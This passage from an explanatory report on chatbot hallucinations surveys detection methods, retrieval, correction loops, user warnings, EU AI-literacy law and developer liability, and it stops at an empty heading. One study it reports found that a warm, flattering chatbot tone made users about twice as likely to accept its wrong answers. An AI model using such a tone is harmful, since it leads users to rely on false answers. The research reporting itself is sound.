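If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If seven are G12C and three are G12D, H is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. Ten different meanings give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. The deployer chooses a value above which the chatbot abstains, searches for more information or warns the user. Another version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them, but counting works about as well and needs only the text.

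An earlier method, SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023), tests whether the extra answers support or contradict the first one. Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to two answers in the consistency check in their *Nature* experiment.

Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may cover different events. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Each claim's score was the average entropy across its questions.

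Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 79%, compared with 69% for a version that ignored meaning and measured only variation in wording.

Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers give the same wrong date, the entropy is zero, as it would be if they all gave the right date. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and later work suggests that such errors are common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of one small model's hallucinations were identical in all ten attempts. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly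 half of the unanimous answers in some datasets were wrong. *HACK* (2025) found that reducing the randomness of the answers made the problem worse with Mistral's models.

Rewording the question may expose some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that at least one rewording corrects from errors that persist under every rewording. It calls the persistent ones "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change from one attempt to the next.

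The method also raises false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The sorting step treated these as different meanings, so the system flagged a correct answer.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A detector can also use the numerical activity inside the model while the model writes an answer. The developer first collects answers already marked right or wrong and records the activity for each one. It then trains a small classifier to predict from this activity whether an answer is wrong. The classifier needs only one answer to each question, so it takes much less computation to run than semantic entropy. But it needs access to the model's internals, which a deployer that buys another company's model usually doesn't have.

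*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mainly using four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC scores for four of the detectors on answers by Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA classifies the model's internal activity, and "stated confidence" means asking the model how sure it is.

| Detector | Questions | Mathematics | Summaries | Code | Use of software tools |
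|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 81% | 83% | 67% | 71% | 93% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 74% | 81% | 64% | 55% | 66% |
| Semantic entropy | 63% | 51% | 52% | 67% | 60% |
| Stated confidence | 68% | 66% | 56% | 59% | 54% |

The classifier scored highest in every column, but it had an advantage. Li and colleagues trained it on one part of each dataset and tested it on another, so it had already learned from similar questions. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on one set of questions and tested it on a different set, its performance fell. Semantic entropy needs no training examples. Its scores here are far below the original 79%, but Li and colleagues used five repeated answers instead of ten, as well as different models and tasks.

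A detector's performance also varies with the model. SEP, a classifier that estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal activity as it produces a single answer, scored 81% on questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B but 66% with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. A developer would therefore have to retest its detector each time it changes models.

A classifier may also miss some falsehoods because, under Guo and Li's limited-memory theorem, a model assigns them the same confidence as facts. Training the classifier on labelled errors can help it catch these falsehoods only if some other part of the model's internal activity distinguishes them from facts.

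Some deployers have only the text of one question and one answer. Software can convert the two texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and look for an unusual relationship between them. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that this can catch an answer that drifts into the wrong subject, such as an account of gene editing that describes protein folding. The method can't detect many ordinary errors, such as naming "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, because the wrong answer is still the kind of answer the question calls for.

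### Checking each claim against sources

A third kind of detector looks for outside evidence, so it can catch an error that the model repeats every time. Min and colleagues developed an early version, FActScore, in 2023. It splits a text into claims that each state one fact and calculates the share that a reference supports. SAFE, from 2024, uses Google to find the evidence. For each claim, a model writes a search query and uses the results to write the next one. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

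SAFE reads only the short excerpts that Google displays, so it can miss a qualification or a table further down the page. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker that opens the sources an answer cites, including PDFs, and stops searching when it has enough evidence. It checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

In one example, a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but describes the benchmark as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when its questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would miss the error.

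Fan and colleagues compared the checkers with two human annotators on about 120 claims from ten answers. Their checker matched the annotators' agreed verdict on whether a source supported a claim 88% of the time, and SAFE did so 82% of the time. The two annotators, who needed about ten hours for the task, agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The sample is small, but the results suggest that reading whole documents helps.

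A detector that checks claims against sources misses claims that repeat a false source. For example, if it finds the same out-of-date election page as the chatbot, it will approve the wrong deadline. Consulting more pages helps only if they did not copy the mistake from one another. Claims that no source mentions pose the same problem as they do for training rewards based on documents.

### Retrieving documents before answering

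With retrieval, the system finds evidence before the model answers. The deployer typically divides a collection of documents into passages and represents each as a list of numbers. When a user asks a question, the system converts the question in the same way, finds the most similar passages and adds them to the model's input. A chatbot with web search uses a search engine to find pages instead.

Fan and colleagues measured how much web search helps on difficult questions. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions on law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model, playing the user, asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the chatbot must cite sources for its factual claims. For each of the first three subjects, the researchers checked five claims per answer in 100 conversations. For programming, they checked whole answers for invented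 software packages and functions. The table shows the percentage that failed.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

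Fan and colleagues call these figures hallucination rates, but the figures differ from both the hallucination rate and the error rate as defined here, because a claim fails if its citation is wrong or the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. The questions are also deliberately obscure (half of those about research concern papers with 5 to 30 citations), and developers have since released newer models.

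Search halved Claude's average failure rate and cut GPT's by more than a quarter, but Claude's rate rose slightly in programming, as did GPT's in law.

Search was better at preventing false references than unsupported claims. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%. But the cited source still failed to support 52% of the claims, down from 74%, so a working link is weak evidence that a claim is true. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

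Retrieval can fail even with a carefully chosen collection of documents. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a research prototype of a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, which runs on an Android device without an internet connection. It searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and gives the best three to Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough for the device. Ren tested it on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. With retrieval, its answers contained 28% of the key facts that doctors had listed, compared with 33% without it. The rate of harmful answers was about 16% in both conditions.

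The wording of a question could change which passages the model received. When a question described a pregnant patient with "severe nausea", the system found a passage on treatment and named suitable drugs. When the question used the medical term "hyperemesis gravidarum" for the same condition, the system retrieved a definition and a study exercise for students, and recommended only an "antiemetic", without naming a drug.

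Discarding passages that scored low on similarity to the question did not solve the problem, because the score was a weak guide to relevance. At the strictest cut-off Ren tested, only 41% of the remaining passages gave complete, specific information, and the system had discarded about three-quarters of the passages that had this information.

The guidelines themselves also contained contradictions. Ren traced 16 apparent errors by the models to these rather than to the models' own mistakes.

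### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can catch most errors and still raise mostly false alarms, because true claims are much more common than false ones. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, 30 of which are false, and a detector catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It would flag 24 false claims and 97 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
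| False claims | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| True claims | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| All claims | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 121 flagged claims are false, about one in five. If the deployer deletes every flagged claim, 6 of the remaining 879 are false, so the share of false claims falls from 3% to about 0.7%. The deletions also remove a tenth of the true claims.

As the chatbot makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the detector's flags are correct. If only three of the 1,000 claims were false, the same detector would flag about two of them along with 100 true ones. With 30 false claims, at least half of the flags would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about 2.5% of the true claims. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

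A second detector helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If it had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were independent, about one false claim would remain, but the two together would delete 19% of the true claims. In practice, two detectors that rely on repeated answers would probably miss many of the same confident errors.

A deployer can also give the flagged claims to a human reviewer instead of deleting them. In the example, the reviewer would find 24 of the 30 errors by reading about an eighth of the claims. Showing the flags to users costs less, but then the benefit depends on how users respond.

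Ren's evaluation gives an example of over-flagging. Ren gave the models relevant guideline passages for 2,989 questions, then used a specialised detector, Lynx-70B, to check whether their answers stayed within those passages. Ren estimated that only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct, although the published breakdown implies higher figures for some models. With the assistant's original instructions, Lynx rightly flagged 79 answers that contradicted the passages or went beyond them. It also flagged 63 answers for omissions and 27 for refusals, which may be unhelpful but are not factual errors.

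### Faulty labels in detection benchmarks

Researchers need to know which answers are false before they can score a detector. They often have another model compare each answer with a short reference answer, but the model may mark a correct answer as false because it includes a true detail that the reference lacks. For example, if the reference is "Canberra", the model may mark "Canberra, which was founded in 1913" as a hallucination.

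Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how much this matters. They had three small models each answer the same 300 questions from three popular datasets, and a person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

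Seven AI judges then labeled the same answers under different instructions. When GPT-5.4 was asked whether the reference supported everything in the answer, its agreement with the human labels (kappa) was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. Agreement rose to between 0.62 and 0.78 when it was asked instead whether the answer contained a contradiction or a false statement.

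The worst result was for answers by Mistral 7B. Under the first instructions, GPT-5.4 marked 144 of the 147 correct answers as hallucinations. Under the second, it wrongly marked 40 but missed 17 real errors. Changing the instructions affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less, so the choice of judge matters as well as the instructions.

Faulty labels can distort comparisons between detectors. A detector that flags long answers may score well because long answers are more likely to add details missing from the reference, while a better detector may lose points for not flagging those details. In the main test of semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues also compared answers with references, but they checked their labels against human judgements. They labelled the claims in the biographies by hand.

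Ren found an extreme case of the same problem. Under one set of instructions, the large model Qwen3.5-397B had the lowest hallucination rate in the comparison by one method (0.97% of answers) and the highest by another (an estimated 96%). Ren rejects the second estimate, which extrapolated from 50 answers per configuration and counted sound medical details as errors if they were missing from the three passages supplied. Qwen wrote the longest answers, so it had the most such details.

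### When a correction introduces an error

A system can ask a model to rewrite a flagged claim instead of deleting it. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, studied this approach with 160 questions based on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims and checked each general medical claim against five retrieved passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that the checker rejected, and the process repeated up to three times.

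They ran every question three times under each of four retrieval set-ups, which gave 1,920 final answers, and examined all 606 of the checker's initial rejections by hand:

| What the rejected claim turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A hallucination that contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
| Consistent with the guidelines | 235 |
| Correct according to another source, with no direct contradiction in the guidelines | 50 |
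| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47% of the claims the checker rejected were hallucinations. The published counts suggest that it rejected just over 2% of the acceptable claims, but there were so many more of these than hallucinations that they made up most of its rejections.

A wrong rejection can do more harm than a wrong flag, because it causes the rewriting model to change a correct claim. The model may introduce an error, or it may weaken the claim until the checker accepts it. Of the claims the checker still rejected at the end, 49 were genuine errors, and the correction process had introduced 17 of them. Still, correction did much more good than harm. It fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations in the study and made four worse or replaced them with new errors.

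Having copies of a model review one another's work is no more dependable. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared single models with three such arrangements, including a debate and a panel whose moderator kept only conclusions that at least two members supported. They tested four models on three clinical tasks and checked the claims in the models' written reasoning. Hallucination clearly fell in four of the 36 comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight. The groups performed the task better than the single model in 23 comparisons, so a more accurate final answer can come with less reliable reasoning.

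When Jang and colleagues showed the four models which of their claims were wrong, all but the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, hallucinated less. This suggests that capable models can often correct an error once something else has found it, which agrees with Masimov and colleagues' conclusion that the checker is the weak point.

### Closed domains with a trusted reference

Detection should work best in a closed domain, where one trusted reference covers the whole subject, so the checker doesn't have to judge which website to believe. The cardiology study is a good test because its authors checked every table and figure in their collection against the original guidelines.

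Even there, a single run caught only 36% to 41% of the known hallucinations. Three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. Both ranges are probably too high, because the known hallucinations included only those that at least one run had flagged.

To estimate what the checker had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found that five were wrong. The sample deliberately included a larger share of doubtful claims than usual. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The errors were small but potentially important. For example, two answers put the threshold for a type of rapid heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

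Masimov and colleagues also report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. That figure is too low because it counts only claims that the checker was still rejecting at the end. The average answer had about seven accepted claims. If each had a 3.2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about one answer in five would contain an error the checker had missed. Given the confidence interval, the share could be anywhere from about 5% to 40%.

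Better checking could lower these figures. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, reviewed 300 of the accepted claims and disputed 11. Three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of the 89 others that the doctor reviewed. A deployer could therefore find many of the remaining errors with little extra work by sending disputed claims to a specialist. But the stronger model also agreed with 113 of the checker's 235 mistaken rejections, so using it to approve automatic corrections would still turn some true claims into false ones.

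A reference also can't settle every question users ask in a closed domain. Most of the cardiology questions described an individual patient, and the system did not check statements about the patient's details because a general guideline can't confirm them. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the goal in medicine as "not elimination but risk reduction". The cardiology results support that view for chatbots that write their own answers.

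Nearly eliminating errors is more realistic for a service that only looks things up. A pharmacy's chatbot could find the entry for a medicine and show the approved dosing text word for word, or decline to answer if it found no matching entry. Because a model would not write the medical content, it could not invent a dose. The system could still select the wrong medicine or repeat a mistake in the entry, but the pharmacy could reduce these risks by asking the user to confirm the name and by keeping the entries up to date. However, such a chatbot could not combine entries or apply them to a patient's circumstances, which is often why people ask a chatbot.

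## Whether users can be taught to catch errors

Users are the last people able to catch errors that get past the developer and the deployer. Researchers have found several ways to make people more suspicious of chatbots, but have had less success in helping them tell wrong answers from right ones. In one experiment, adding expressions of uncertainty to a chatbot's answers raised the share of questions people answered correctly from 64% to 73%, compared with 74% for people who had no chatbot.

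The main ways to help users catch errors are a standing disclaimer, doubt expressed in the answer, links or highlights that prompt users to check, and training in AI literacy (an understanding of what AI systems can and can't do).

### How well people judge an answer by reading it

Confident, fluent text gives readers little help in catching errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people in the United States a series of questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers worked out each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible responses.

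In the first experiment, 122 of the participants saw the models' usual explanations. These participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 60%, not much better than guessing (50%). The models' own confidence had an AUROC of 75% to 78%, so it contained information about their reliability that the explanations didn't convey. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

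The other 179 participants saw explanations of different lengths. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest were about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. They scored 54% with the longest explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could be chance.

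### Standing disclaimers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini display a line like "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. The line reminds users that errors happen, but it is the same for every answer, so it can't tell them which answers to check. (Whether it also limits a company's legal liability is a separate question.)

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a more detailed warning would work better than the usual disclaimer. They randomly divided 500 US adults into groups. One group of 116 saw only the disclaimer. The other 384 people first read a series of cards. Each card described one risk of language models, gave an example of a faulty health conversation and explained what was wrong with it. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and rated their trust in chatbots for health information on a five-point scale.

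The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73, a fall of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered it by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about general risks. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Confidence was rated 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those with the least understanding of language models trusted them most. The cards narrowed this gap, which was one benefit of reducing trust. But someone who distrusts every answer will also reject the right ones, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how many errors people caught. Every group saw some warning, so the experiment also doesn't show what the usual disclaimer achieves.

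### Doubt expressed in the answer

Unlike a disclaimer, a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" can be limited to doubtful answers. Such wording strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's".

In another early experiment, from 2024, Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and also let them search the web. One group worked without a chatbot, and the others saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For two of the groups, the researchers added expressions of doubt to some answers.

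| Group | Final answer matched the chatbot's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no doubt expressed | 81% | 64% |
| Chatbot, "It's unclear, but it seems like" | 78% | 68% |
| Chatbot, "I'm not sure, but it seems like" | 75% | 73% |
| No chatbot | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person wording made a statistically significant difference. The chatbot had done a lot of harm because it was wrong half the time, and this wording undid most of it. With a chatbot that is usually right, the same wording could lower accuracy by leading people to reject correct answers. The wording also made people less willing to rely on the system, which partly supports Xing's concern that users would leave a chatbot that often expresses uncertainty.

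Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, now recommends first-person wording of this kind. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their users.

Expressions of doubt are more useful when they match how likely the model is to be wrong. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had answers worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the models' actual confidence. They then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence. In those cases, people's overall confidence in the answers was more accurate, and they were better at picking which answers to doubt.

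However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. When they learned that an answer was doubtful, they had only their own knowledge to help them find a better one. Wording that accurately reflects the model's confidence also can't warn users about a falsehood if the model's confidence in it is as high as for a fact.

### Links and highlights

A link to a source makes an answer easier to check, because the reader doesn't have to search for one. But many people don't open it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds of their answers, but they had clicked on a link for only about a third. One participant explained that a link's title was enough if it matched the chatbot's answer.

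In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people do when they are free to check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show they recognised themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered half of each person's questions wrongly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

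Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended almost entirely on the person. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People were no more likely to open these pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The chatbot's links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary pages they opened.

Opening more web pages was not associated with higher accuracy. The study's design may partly explain this. The researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could seem to confirm it. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but the benefit was clear only on questions the chatbot had answered correctly. The participants may also be unusual, since most people who started the survey left rather than install the tracking extension.

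The chatbot's tone also affected whether people agreed with its errors. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave some participants a warm version, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. Only seven of the 199 mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided what to trust. A developer can remove this source of error without asking users to do anything.

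Highlighting can direct users' attention to particular statements. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighted expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance, though results varied between tasks and people. If a detector chooses what to highlight, users also have to check its false alarms. In the earlier example, about one flag in five was correct, so a user who checked several flags and found nothing wrong would have good reason to ignore the next.

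Even experts who read the sources can be misled by them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw a retrieval system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

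The table covers the cases where following or resisting the system mattered most.

| | No source seemed to support the system's answer | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician at first wrong: physician adopted the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| System wrong, physician at first right: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

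Reading the sources was a sensible strategy on average, because the system was right far more often when a source seemed to support its answer. But physicians usually gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. There were few such cases. The researchers also did not assign the supporting sources at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

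### Training in AI literacy

Training users could in principle help with every chatbot they use, including those whose deployers do nothing to prevent errors, but it is hard to show that training changes what people do. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, write that the evidence for training educators rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. A teacher can correctly answer a test question about hallucinations and still copy a false date into a worksheet.

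*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports an experiment in which people learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. They scored higher on a scale of AI literacy than a control group (55.2 versus 51.4, a statistically significant difference), with the largest gain in understanding data. But they were almost no better at recognising persuasion by AI, the study's main focus (5.5 versus 5.4). The experiment did not test factual errors, so it is only indirect evidence about whether training helps people catch them.

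More encouragingly, Yazan and colleagues found that when the chatbot was wrong, participants who rated their familiarity with seven terms about AI and chatbots one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher odds of choosing the right answer. These participants did not check more often, so they may have been better at weighing what they found. But nobody had trained them for the experiment, and people who know a lot about chatbots may differ from others in many other ways.

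Existing knowledge also seems to affect how people use a warning. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the risk cards were associated with more confidence about when to rely on a chatbot among people who knew more about AI, and less confidence among people who don't enjoy analytical thinking. A single course or warning is therefore unlikely to suit everyone. Researchers could test training better by assigning it at random and counting the errors people catch in their own work some weeks later.

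### Why checking pays less as models improve

Checking takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being wrong, a check catches a share d of errors, and acting on an error would cost the user L. If a check costs C, it is worth making when

p × d × L > C.

For example, a user might want to know the deadline for claiming a $500 refund, where a wrong answer would cost them the whole amount. Checking the chatbot's answer catches 80% of errors and takes six minutes, which is worth $2 to someone who values their time at $20 an hour.

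| Chance the answer is wrong | Expected loss without a check | Loss prevented by checking | Net benefit of checking | Smallest loss that justifies a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25.00 | $20.00 | $18.00 | $50 |
| 1% | $5.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $250 |
| 0.1% | $0.50 | $0.40 | −$1.60 | $2,500 |

With the most accurate model, the user does better on average by not checking, even though one user in a thousand will lose $500. Checking can also cancel the benefit of using a chatbot. If the chatbot saved this user five minutes compared with an ordinary search, adding a six-minute check would make it a minute slower than the search.

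Users usually won't know p, and they learn less from experience as errors become rarer. Someone who thoroughly checks 20 answers has a 64% chance of finding at least one error if 5% of answers are wrong, but only a 2% chance if 0.1% are. People who check many answers and find nothing are likely to stop checking, even when the stakes are high. If developers remove the obvious errors first, the remaining ones may also be harder to notice. Kim's and Yazan's teams both used chatbots that were wrong half the time, so their participants had more reason to be alert than ordinary users do.

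### What users know and what they lack

The best case for educating users is that they know their own circumstances. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller might be settling an argument or about to give it to a child. Both requests may be worded identically, so neither the chatbot nor its deployer can set the right threshold for how certain each answer must be. Users also know whether they live in England or Scotland, and so whether a rule that the chatbot presents as British applies to them.

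Education that builds on this knowledge can teach people to check the few answers where an error would have serious consequences and to accept the risk on the rest, so they don't have to learn to recognise false statements. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest people can make such distinctions. The risk cards reduced people's preference for chatbots over ordinary search for medical questions and for help in living with a condition (by about 0.3 standard deviations each), but had no clear effect for companionship or advice on healthy habits.

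Users who could spot an error often wouldn't have needed to ask the chatbot, which is the strongest argument against relying on education. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they did slightly worse than the model, answering 33% of those questions correctly compared with its 39%.

Expertise helps users catch errors, but experts still miss some. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the system gave them a wrong one. Lawyers have also filed court documents citing cases that chatbots invented.

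This argument is weaker for facts that are easier to check than to find. A voter who doesn't know when an election is can confirm a date on the official website in a minute. The argument is much stronger when checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, as with a diagnosis or a legal argument. A user can then know that an error would be serious but have no practical way to find it without consulting a professional.

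### The duty to support AI literacy in EU law

The European Union has made AI literacy a legal duty for organisations. The original Article 4 of the AI Act, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that text with a weaker duty on 27 July 2026.

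Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy among the same people. They must consider those people's knowledge, experience and training, the setting in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect. Under the new text, organisations don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. According to the preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

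The duty is still binding. According to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, legislators rejected both the purely voluntary version that EU governments wanted and the European Parliament's more prescriptive one. The firm calls the final version an "obligation of means", which requires an organisation to take steps but not to achieve a particular result. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must adopt recommendations that set common objectives.

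A hospital whose nurses consult a chatbot at work therefore has to support their AI literacy, but it doesn't have to show that they catch more errors afterwards. The duty doesn't cover members of the public who use a chatbot for themselves. From 2 August 2026, Article 50 separately requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), but someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about a medicine already knows that.

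## The case for holding developers responsible

When a chatbot's error harms someone, that person bears the loss unless the law makes someone else pay. Courts in the United States and China have asked whether the developer took reasonable care, and have not held developers liable just because a model made an error. In May 2026 a Munich court went further and ordered Google to stop making certain false statements, regardless of whether it had been careless. The order did not include damages.

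### Fault-based and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful.

Suppose a chatbot with no safeguards would make 1,000 harmful errors a year, each costing someone $1,000. The developer can choose between four levels of precaution:

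| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Errors left | Harm left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Retrieval | $100,000 | 300 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Retrieval and a detector | $200,000 | 100 | $100,000 | **$300,000** |
| Retrieval, a detector and human review | $1,200,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $1,210,000 |

A court would probably consider the precautions in the third row reasonable care. Adding the detector costs $100,000 and prevents $200,000 of harm, while adding human review costs $1 million and prevents only $90,000.

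Under a fault rule, a developer that takes the precautions in the third row pays $200,000 for them, and the injured people bear the remaining $100,000 in losses. Under strict liability, assuming each harmful error counts as a defect, the developer pays the full $300,000. The third row is the developer's cheapest option under either rule. If it stopped at retrieval under a fault rule, it would be careless and would owe $300,000 in compensation on top of the $100,000 it had spent.

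The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Both encourage the same care if courts set the negligence standard correctly, but strict liability also makes a company consider whether to offer a risky service at all. It also gives developers a reason to look for better safeguards that no court yet requires, because every error they prevent saves them money.

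The choice of rule matters because some errors remain after reasonable precautions. If developers could eliminate errors cheaply, any remaining error would be evidence of carelessness, and the developer would usually pay under both rules. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (2026) identifies whether liability depends on eliminating hallucinations or on reasonably reducing their risks as a recurring issue in recent cases.

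Abstention makes the fault rule harder to apply. A developer can prevent almost any error by making the model decline to answer more often, so a court can't excuse an error simply because the model lacked the answer. The court has to decide whether a careful developer would have let the model answer at that level of confidence.

Strict liability has a similar difficulty, because the injured person must still show that the product was defective. In many US states, someone who challenges a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That is close to asking whether the company took reasonable care.

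### Why make the developer pay

The main argument is that developers control how the model works. They choose the training text, the rewards used in fine-tuning and when the model declines to answer. Users can't change any of these, and a deployer that buys access to another company's model can change only some of them. Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) attributed AI-written answers to Google on the grounds that only Google could influence the system and its algorithms.

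Developers also profit from the answers. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, argues that current incentives encourage companies to reduce their liability and maximise profit "rather than making the technology more truthful" (University of Oxford, 2024). If a developer keeps the revenue from a confident chatbot while other people bear the harm from its errors, the developer has too little reason to make the chatbot more cautious.

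A third argument comes from product liability law. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court reasoned that an injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it, while a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost across its customers. If one user in 100,000 lost $5,000 to a chatbot's errors each year, full compensation would cost the developer five cents per user annually.

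The argument that developers are responsible because they control the system is contested. A developer controls the system as a whole but can't predict each answer, and courts have disagreed about which kind of control matters. The argument that developers can spread losses works best for serious harms that are easy to prove. For small losses, investigating a claim could cost more than the compensation.

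### A legal duty to tell the truth

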